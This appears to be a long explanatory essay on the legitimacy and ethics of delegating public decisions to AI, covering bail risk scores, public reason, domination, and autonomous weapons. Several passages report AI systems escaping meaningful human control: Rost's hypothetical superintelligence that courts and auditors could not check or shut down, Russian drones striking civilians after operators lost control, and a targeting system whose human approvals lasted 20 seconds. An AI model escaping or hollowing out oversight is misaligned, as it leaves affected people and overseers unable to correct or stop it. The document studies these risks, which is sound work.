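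They still conclude that law can exist without an intention behind it. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire law from his 49-word prompt. The 35-member council had already adopted it. He had kept its origin secret because he thought his colleagues would otherwise have refused to vote on it.

The case supports the claim that a law's words needn't express the intentions of whoever produced them. But ChatGPT had no authority, because the text became law only when the council adopted it. Rabanos and Spaić themselves say that legal authority always depends on a rule that confers it, and no rule had given ChatGPT the power to legislate.

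Power can pass to software more easily than authority can. Lazar thinks a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise and isn't under anyone's effective control. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases. If he is right, a company might have the authority to make a decision while its software has the power. The company then couldn't credibly promise that the software would stay within the limits of that authority.

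### Reasons that everyone could accept

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Citizens disagree about religion and much of morality, so he thought they should defend those essentials with "public reasons", which rely on common sense, widely shared beliefs and uncontroversial science. In 2018 Reuben Binns proposed using public reason to settle disputes between people who make algorithmic decisions and people subject to them. A lender that charged divorced applicants more because it thought divorce sinful would fail this test, but one that did so because divorced borrowers defaulted more often would at least be giving the right kind of reason.

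Stone and Mittelstadt object that public reason leaves most design choices undecided. Rawls meant it for the basic structure of society, where agreement is easier, but the people who build a risk tool must settle far more detailed questions. Suppose a court can set its tool in two ways. Under the stricter setting, it detains 30 people who would not have reoffended and releases 10 who will. Under the more lenient one, it detains 15 and releases 20. The lenient setting spares 15 people a needless detention but releases 10 more reoffenders, so it is better only if releasing a reoffender is less than 1.5 times as bad as detaining someone needlessly. Reasonable people disagree about that ratio, and both sides can defend their answers with public reasons.

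Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. The first is for systems that influence major institutions so much that they have become part of society's basic structure, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued. The second is for fairly uniform groups, such as the members of one profession, who may share enough beliefs to settle the details. Outside these cases, public reason can still rule out bad justifications, but someone has to choose among the remaining settings.

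*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Engel and his colleagues gave moral dilemmas to four language models. In one, a medical team could save five patients only by sacrificing another who would otherwise survive. Claude was very reluctant to do this, while Gemini, Mistral and Llama were quite willing. Instructions to reason differently had a clear effect on Gemini, some on Mistral and hardly any on Llama. Newer models may answer differently, but a government that uses a language model to help draft its rules on emergency care may adopt a moral view that came from a software company and that nobody in the government has discussed.

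### Giving people equal influence

People will disagree about where to set the court's tool, and democratic authorisation gives each of them an equal say. Stone and Mittelstadt draw on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who traces the problem with power to the inequality between those who decide and those who live with the decision. Equal influence removes that inequality, but it doesn't guarantee better or fairer decisions.

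Having people approve every system would also take a very long time. A parliament that sat for 1,200 hours a year would need over four years to spend an hour on each of 5,000 systems, and by then many of them would have changed. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that elected bodies can leave the technical work to experts. Legislatures already decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer needs and which kinds of discrimination are unlawful, but they don't set anybody's premium. They could set similar limits for whole classes of software.

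This reply depends on legislators being able to tell technical questions from political ones. Northpointe's choice about which errors COMPAS should equalise between racial groups looked like statistics, so a legislature that left statistics to the experts would have left them that choice too. A related worry is that permission can be too broad for voters to foresee how it will be used. When Congress granted the general power behind WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI-assisted reviews, few voters could have imagined software helping to decide whether an old woman gets a back injection.

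But authorisation can come in degrees. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that wealth and education give some citizens much more influence than others, and infer that a decision becomes less legitimate the further the process falls short of equality. Similarly, we could say that a decision is less legitimate the vaguer the mandate behind it. On that view, WISeR has some democratic authority, but would have more if Congress had voted on it specifically.

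Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, think approval from a national legislature isn't enough to make automated authority legitimate. They draw on early modern Protestant political thought, in which authority comes from agreements among communities that keep some power of their own. Mei and Broyde would therefore let bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils approve or reject algorithmic tools within their own domains. They would also let individuals resist systems that intrude on matters of conscience.

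A veto would give tenants bargaining power that they lack in a national election, but it could also hurt people without a seat on the tenant council. If established tenants blocked the software that scores applications for emergency grants, newcomers facing eviction might wait weeks longer for an answer. Omar's city would need a rule about whose approval counts, and the people most affected by a grants system are often those who haven't applied yet.

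In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar asks on what basis AI laboratories could consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue a technology that might be so disruptive. Companies don't normally need a vote before they invent something, but they often need approval before exposing the public to serious danger, as with new medicines and nuclear reactors. The case for requiring authorisation to build the most powerful AI therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it is.

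### Does AI raise a new problem?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI creates any new need for legitimation. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he argued in 2023 that governments use AI within systems that were already coercive, and that AI doesn't make the coercion more pervasive. On this view, a court that already had the right to detain people before trial doesn't need new permission to use AI.

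Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the test should be whether there is a new relation of power, not whether there is coercion. Such a relation arises when a new party shares in the decision or an existing party gains a different kind of power. COMPAS did both by giving Northpointe a share in the decision and giving judges secret scores to rely on.

The reply is persuasive about COMPAS, but not every use of software changes who decides. If Omar's council had published a points system and paid a company to put the same rules into a program, Himmelreich would be right that nothing important had changed. If the company chose the points, it would share the council's power. The council could take that power back by examining the points, changing those it disagreed with and adopting the result as its own policy. It would have to do this again whenever an update changed the points.

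### Power that nobody can check

Suppose a landlord owns every flat in a town and may evict anyone without giving a reason. He is kind and has never evicted anyone. His tenants still laugh at his jokes and hesitate to report a broken boiler, because they are safe only while he stays kind.

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination. Someone dominates a person if he can interfere with her arbitrarily, even if he never does. On this view, a marketplace that can suspend any seller without explanation dominates its sellers, even if its software has never made a mistake. A rule that sellers could enforce before an independent tribunal would help, but better software wouldn't.

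The right to contest a decision is therefore valuable for more than correcting errors. Even a seller who never appeals is freer if the marketplace knows that she could. This right also requires less of people than consent or equal influence does, because they needn't have chosen the system or voted on it. But a tribunal that can only check whether the marketplace followed its own rules gives sellers little protection against bad rules, so they also need some control over the rules. Pettit himself requires citizens to have an equal share of control over the state.

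Rost applies the idea to a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited role in government. Even if it were perfectly benevolent, it would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it. He tests such an arrangement against six requirements, including accountability, the ability to shut the system down and limits on its remit. The arrangement fails four, and he thinks better institutions could fix only two of those failures. The other two are that citizens couldn't follow the system's reasons and could never match its abilities closely enough to control it.

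Rost also argues that the usual checks on power would fail together. Courts, auditors and legislatures can normally catch one another's mistakes, but having all three would be little better than having one if none of them could understand what the system was doing, or if they all relied on the system to explain it.

His conclusions concern a system that doesn't exist. A court with the right documents can examine today's credit scores, and SCHUFA's customers could find fault with its new score once they knew the 12 factors behind it. When people can't check such systems now, it is usually because of secrecy, cost or lack of time, which a legislature could address. As systems become harder to understand, ordering companies to disclose more will do less to fix the problem.

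### Whether people accept it

While all these theories concern when an organisation is entitled to decide, a separate body of research studies legitimacy in the descriptive sense, meaning when people believe it is entitled to. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy if the public didn't recognise its right to govern. He points to social media, which gave people far more power to publish and organise but left many of them asking why a few companies should set the rules. Like Lazar, he thinks Meta's Oversight Board doesn't answer that question, however good its procedures are.

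Early experiments found that people disliked algorithms, but Engel reports that more recent work finds that attitudes depend on the context and on how an institution designs the system. In 2026, Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach found that people see public decisions as fairer when given reasons for them, and that giving reasons can help close the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions.

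This is useful to a council that wants tenants to accept its decisions, but it doesn't show that the council deserves their acceptance. If tenants judge fairness by the letter they receive, a council could win their approval by improving its letters without changing its software.

Research on beliefs can also test how much people care about who decides. In a 2024 laboratory experiment on taxes, which didn't involve AI, Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale had participants earn money through a tedious task and asked them to pay 30% of it in tax. The tax went to one or more of ten organisations. Participants could leave the choice of recipient to chance, or pay to have some influence over it. They were willing to pay more for voting rules that gave them more influence, and they paid their tax more honestly under those rules.

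Most participants believed, correctly, that the others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable, and the researchers concluded that people wanted influence mainly to get the money to causes they liked. The result may therefore be weaker support for having a say than it appears. If the same is true of automated decisions, many people may not mind who controls a system as long as it gives them what they want. Stone and Mittelstadt could accept this and still hold that it matters who controls the system, just as it would matter who had been managing your friend's account even if she were delighted with her returns and never asked.

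## What do ethical theories say about handing decisions to machines?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether it matters who makes a decision, as long as the decision is good. For example, a court may have to decide whether to jail Isaac until his burglary trial or let him go home, and an army may have to decide whom to kill in a town its enemy holds. Each could leave the choice to a person, show that person a recommendation from software, or let the software choose alone.

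Consequentialists judge a policy by its results, so they would let software decide if that led to better results than the alternatives. If software would jail fewer harmless people and prevent more crime than human judges, anyone who insists on a human judge has to justify that choice to the additional prisoners and victims.

### Could an algorithm make better bail decisions?

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues published the best-known evidence that it could. They trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and compared its choices with the judges'. As with Ruth's loan, nobody knows what would have happened under the opposite decision, in this case whether jailed defendants would have missed their court dates if released. The researchers overcame much of this problem by using differences in how often judges released defendants.

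Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The court assigns cases at random, so both judges see similar people. The researchers can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then count how many of the other 80 got into trouble. The lenient judge released all 80, so their outcomes are on record. The researchers can then compare that count with the count for the strict judge's 80.

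On this comparison, the algorithm could match the strict judges' reduction in crime (mostly failures to return to court) while jailing fewer than half as many additional people. The judges did especially badly with the riskiest 1% of defendants. They released almost half, and 56% of those released failed to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, explain that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. The judges tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious.

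Kleinberg and his colleagues also simulated replacing the judges altogether. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities.

These larger figures depend on assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, and no court ever let the algorithm decide. The algorithm was also more sophisticated than the tools courts use, most of which rely on older and simpler statistics. Given one defendant who goes on to offend or miss court and one who doesn't, the usual pretrial tools score the first higher 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

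### What judges did with the scores

The simpler tool in the Dane County trial changed few of the judge's decisions, didn't make them more accurate, and would have done worse alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases without a recommendation and about 26% with one, although the judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its advice. The tool alone would have imposed cash bail in about 36% of cases, including on more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model that the researchers tested also did worse than the judge, though newer models might do better.

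Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Recommendations seem to matter more in close cases. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in close cases by 30–40%.

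The judges may have wanted protection from blame as much as information. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases somebody who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when she jails somebody harmless. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains that this imbalance may push judges towards harsh decisions. A lenient recommendation gives the judge something to point to if a release goes wrong.

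Fear of blame can also lead people to follow a machine's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

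A consequentialist therefore has to assess the whole arrangement, including the algorithm's accuracy, the judge and the next election. On this evidence, she would let New York test the algorithm in real cases but would leave Dane County's decisions to the judge. By the same test, she would let software choose targets in war if this led to fewer deaths overall, counting deaths in any wars that cheaper weapons make more likely, though no army can run a randomised trial to find out whether it would.

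Even with perfect evidence, many people would object to how consequentialists add up gains and losses. Suppose software frees 50 harmless people whom a judge would have jailed, and jails ten harmless people whom she would have released. There are 40 fewer wrongful detentions, but the ten gain nothing from the freedom of the 50, and they may feel entitled to a better justification than the lower total.

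### Someone who can grasp the reasons

Immanuel Kant held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. For many Kantians, this implies that if you take away someone's liberty, you owe that person reasons they can understand and dispute. Software can print reasons, but if it can't understand them, it can't vouch for them or recognize when the person has given a good answer. *AI and the future of IR* argues that machines currently lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires.

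The philosopher Linda Eggert gives a fuller account of what is missing, which she calls moral receptiveness. A receptive agent notices that something matters morally, can reason about how it bears on other considerations, and wants to get the decision right. Eggert points out that we wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge. Most of us would probably still object if he had an excellent record of predicting crime.

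But many human officials apply rules mechanically. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a rule using only two factors best described 75.5% of participants' bail decisions. In an older study, judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If Isaac's judge jails everyone the prosecutor wants jailed, her ability to grasp reasons does not help him.

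A Kantian can reply that such a judge wrongs Isaac too, so the objection is a reason to improve the courts rather than replace the judges. A simple rule may also predict a judge's decisions in ordinary cases even if she reaches them another way. If Isaac tells her that he is the only person caring for his dying mother, she can see why that matters even if she has never heard it before. Software can take it into account only if its design allows for facts of that kind.

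This reply works if the judge listens, but it is much weaker if she could listen and almost never does. It would be hard to justify many extra wrongful detentions to preserve an ability she rarely uses. The Kantian view of bail therefore requires more than keeping a human in charge. A court may use a score, but the judge must decide for reasons she accepts and can defend to Isaac, and she needs enough time to hear him.

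In war, a Kantian would forbid software from choosing which people to kill, but she could accept a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because such a system doesn't judge people. Both positions depend on current machines being unable to grasp moral reasons, and she would have to reconsider them if a machine could.

### The person with the strongest complaint

Contractualists ask whether we could justify a practice to each person it affects. In the version developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject. What counts is the strength of each individual's complaint, not the total of everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a court can choose between three ways of dealing with 1,000 defendants who would cause no trouble if released:

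| Arrangement | Wrongly jailed | Can they speak to someone who could release them? |
|---|---|---|
| A judge hears every case | 100 | Yes |
| Software decides alone | 70 | No |
| Software decides, but a judge hears anyone it would jail | 50 | Yes |

If Isaac is one of the 70 whom the software would wrongly jail, he can complain about the mistake and about having nobody to appeal to. The court has a decent answer to the first complaint. Before anyone knew who would be unlucky, the software reduced every harmless defendant's risk of being jailed from 10% to 7%, and Isaac would probably have chosen the lower risk himself.

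The court has no good answer to Isaac's other complaint, because it could have given him a hearing. A hearing would take a judge perhaps half an hour, whereas a mistake could keep Isaac in jail for weeks and make him lose his job. He can therefore reasonably reject the use of software to decide his case without a hearing. The court must also consider people who might suffer if hearings lead it to release someone dangerous, since their complaint could be at least as strong as his.

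If hearings never changed the result, Isaac's complaint that he can't appeal would be much weaker. He might still value being heard, but that would hardly justify a system that wrongly jails 30 more people like him.

Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's complaints. Johann Frick has defended comparing their prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky, which favours software that makes fewer mistakes. Others compare how people actually end up, so a man whom a judge would have released can complain that he was jailed because of the software, however good his chances looked beforehand.

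A bigger difficulty is that contractualists struggle to account for how many people a choice affects. Suppose a change would spare 1,000 people a week in jail each but put one other man in jail for a year. It would reduce total detention by about 18 years. But his complaint is much stronger than any one of theirs, so he could apparently veto the change, and many people would think that gives him too much power.

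In war, the strength of the complaint about having no one to appeal to depends on what the weapon replaces. A civilian can't plead with a pilot 10,000 metres above her, so she loses little if software chooses where the bomb falls, and gains a lot if it makes fewer mistakes than the pilot. But a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is appealing to the infantryman in front of him, so he could reasonably reject replacing that infantryman with a weapon that can't recognise surrender.

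### Skills that need practice

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, much as builders learn by building. Virtue ethicists, who follow him in putting character at the centre of morality, therefore care about what delegation does to the person who delegates. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned of "moral deskilling". Factory machines had taken over work through which craftsmen learned and kept their skills, and she argued that newer technology, such as automated weapons, could erode moral skills in the same way. She also thought technology could improve moral skills if people designed and used it well.

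*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes following rules from exercising judgement, and notes that every choice open to a military leader may harm somebody. A commander who has never had to make such a choice may lack the judgement to notice when software has made it badly. The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks this kind of judgement has already begun to decline. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she says that ethics has taken "a leave of absence" in militaries that rely heavily on AI.

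Israel's targeting in Gaza may be an example. Roth's *AI weapons systems are already here* describes Lavender, a system that used phone data to pick out suspected members of Hamas. One intelligence officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human". In 2024 the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to check targets independently. If the officer's account is right, his work gave him almost no practice at judging whether to kill someone. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, warn that an appearance of precision can hide this sort of moral disengagement, though they would authorise systems that clearly explain their reasons.

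The evidence from courts is less worrying. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. This suggests that the judges hadn't handed their decisions over, though it doesn't show that they kept their moral skills.

The same research raises a problem for virtue ethics, because practice improves a skill only if people can learn from their mistakes. A judge can spend 20 years jailing people without finding out which of them were harmless. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that most judges, despite plenty of practice, did no better than random when they overrode an algorithm.

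Isaac could also object that his liberty shouldn't be put at risk to keep a judge in practice. If software would treat him better, it seems wrong to leave him with a worse judge for that reason. Hospitals face a similar problem with trainee surgeons, and they reduce it through simulation and close supervision. A court could likewise have judges work through closed cases and then discuss what happened to the defendants they would have released.

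On this view, software may help judges decide bail as long as they keep making and defending real decisions. Armies should be much slower to delegate decisions in war, because soldiers need to be able to recognise when not to shoot, and they are unlikely to develop that ability by approving a list of targets.

### Can a machine's harm be a side effect?

The theories so far mostly ask whether to delegate. Eggert asks whether the moral rules for harming people still apply in the same way once we have done so. One of the most important is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. It permits an act that causes serious harm only if the act meets four conditions:

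1. The act isn't wrong in itself.
2. The agent doesn't aim at the harm.
3. The harm isn't the means by which the agent achieves the good result.
4. The good result is important enough to justify the harm.

Suppose two pilots each drop a bomb that kills 20 civilians and shortens a just war by a month. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die. The other bombs a market to terrify the population into surrender. The benefit and the harm are the same in both cases, but the doctrine of double effect forbids bombing the market because the deaths are the means of ending the war. It may permit bombing the factory because the deaths there contribute nothing to the pilot's plan.

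Now suppose an autonomous weapon chooses the target and has no intentions. If we apply the doctrine literally, the weapon meets the second and third conditions whatever it bombs, because it intends nothing. Only the fourth condition would still restrict it, so it could bomb the market whenever enough good came of it. An army could then use the weapon for attacks that its pilots may not carry out. Eggert calls this the problem of "perverting permissibility".

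We could avoid this by treating every death the weapon's users foresee as intended. That would forbid bombing the market, but also bombing the factory and almost any other attack near civilians. Some pacifists would welcome this, but anyone else has to find another way to distinguish the two attacks.

The most obvious approach is to apply the doctrine to the people who set the weapon's objective. If the objective was to destroy factories, the deaths nearby are a side effect of their plan. If it was to weaken the enemy's will to fight and the weapon attacked the market, they may never have thought of killing shoppers. Like the landlord who let software choose how to raise his rents, they were reckless if they suspected the weapon might choose such a target, but it is unclear whether they intended the deaths.

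The army's engineers can also examine the plan itself. Suppose the weapon's software gives the attacks on the factory and the market 50 points each for contributing to victory. The engineers can remove the civilians from the simulation and run it again. The attack on the factory still earns 50 points, because destroying it is useful whether or not anybody lives nearby, but the attack on the market earns none, because its value came from the terror the deaths would cause. The attack on the market therefore uses the civilians as a means, and a rule could forbid any attack that loses value when they are removed. Such a rule would preserve much of what matters in double effect without requiring the machine to have intentions. But it works only if the engineers can see how the software values its options, which may be impossible with an opaque system.

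Eggert suggests focusing on the rights of potential victims, for example with a rule that a weapon must never kill civilians. She also thinks the rules for machines should be stricter than those for soldiers. We may excuse a terrified 19-year-old soldier who shoots a farmer by mistake, but that excuse doesn't apply to software or to the people who wrote it, who were probably safe at the time.

How much this matters depends on whether the doctrine of double effect is right about human beings. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon both doubted that a person's intentions determine whether an act is permissible. They thought a pilot deciding whether he may bomb the factory should consider what the attack will do, not his own motives. If they were right, replacing the pilot with a machine removes nothing that affected whether the attack was permissible, though we may still think worse of a pilot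 who wanted civilians to die.

Double effect matters less for bail, because a court that jails Isaac to prevent a crime intends his detention as the means of preventing it, whether or not the court used a score. It matters more whether he has done anything to lose his right to be free before his trial. A score based on how similar people behaved is weak evidence of that, and so is a judge's hunch. The ethics of harming therefore gives us reason to limit pretrial detention, whether a judge or a machine decides.

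### Machines that choose whom to kill

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike, and it need not use AI. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones that their operators no longer controlled attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that their software guided them towards fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy as they ran for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported case of such weapons being used against civilians, though he says the civilians weren't the target.

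So the three deaths were apparently neither the aim of the attack nor a means to that aim. Moffett still thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. He thinks we can criticise the attack without deciding what the drone intended, because people chose its targets before launching it.

Moffett also fears that military AI reduces civilians to data points. This is close to the dignity objection, which Christof Heyns, a United Nations human rights expert, helped bring into the debate in 2013. According to this objection, a machine that kills a person because she matches a pattern wrongs her by failing to recognise that a human life is at stake, even if she is a legitimate target whom a soldier would also have killed.

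But an artillery shell can't recognise anyone's humanity either. A gunner may know only the target's coordinates, and a soldier who sees his victim's face may kill him out of hatred. Defenders of the objection can answer that somebody at least decided to fire the shell at that place and at that moment. The closest older comparison is the landmine, which kills whoever sets it off. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because they kill and maim civilians, often long after a war ends. Dignity does seem to matter, but it is hard to show that it outweighs many lives.

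The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons could save lives. A robot doesn't panic or seek revenge, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can wait until it is sure of its target. If such weapons killed half as many civilians, few people would ask their own army to use the deadlier method for the sake of dignity. But the claim is hard to check. As A News notes, the public often can't tell how much humans were involved in a particular attack, so nobody outside the military can reliably compare the two methods.

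Soldiers can also refuse to kill. Roth recalls that Egypt's army made clear in 2011 that it wouldn't fire on the protesters in Tahrir Square, which ensured President Hosni Mubarak's fall. Conscience would not have stopped machines from firing. Other armies have fired on protesters, so human conscience isn't a reliable safeguard, but a ruler who needs thousands of people to obey him risks their refusal, and autonomous weapons would remove that risk.

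In her later essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Schwarz doubts that making weapons comply with the law is enough. She traces the word "responsibility" to the idea of answering somebody, and argues that it requires us to regard everyone affected by force as human beings and not as "datapoints". In her view, much of the work on "responsible AI" concentrates on legal compliance, though what is lawful isn't always ethical. She wants us to ask whether current practice is likely to lead to a more violent future.

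This is a good reply to the claim that fewer people will die. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes a month, each killing two civilians on average. New software makes the strikes more precise and halves the deaths per strike, but it also finds targets so quickly that the army now makes 300 strikes a month. Civilian deaths rise from 200 a month to 300. A consequentialist should find this as troubling as Schwarz does.

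In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted them to complete by the end of the year. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

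The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people fits the Kantian view and the dignity objection well. A consequentialist would have more reason to support the ban on unpredictable weapons, since she might accept a weapon that targeted people if it reliably spared civilians.

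Roth says that American and Russian lawyers had already weakened a provision in the experts' report requiring humans to review targets that AI develops. He also objects that the report covers only war, so it wouldn't stop a government from using these weapons against its own protesters. The talks focus on fully autonomous weapons and largely leave out software that proposes targets for ordinary bombs, even though an officer who approves each target in 20 seconds leaves most of the decision to the software.
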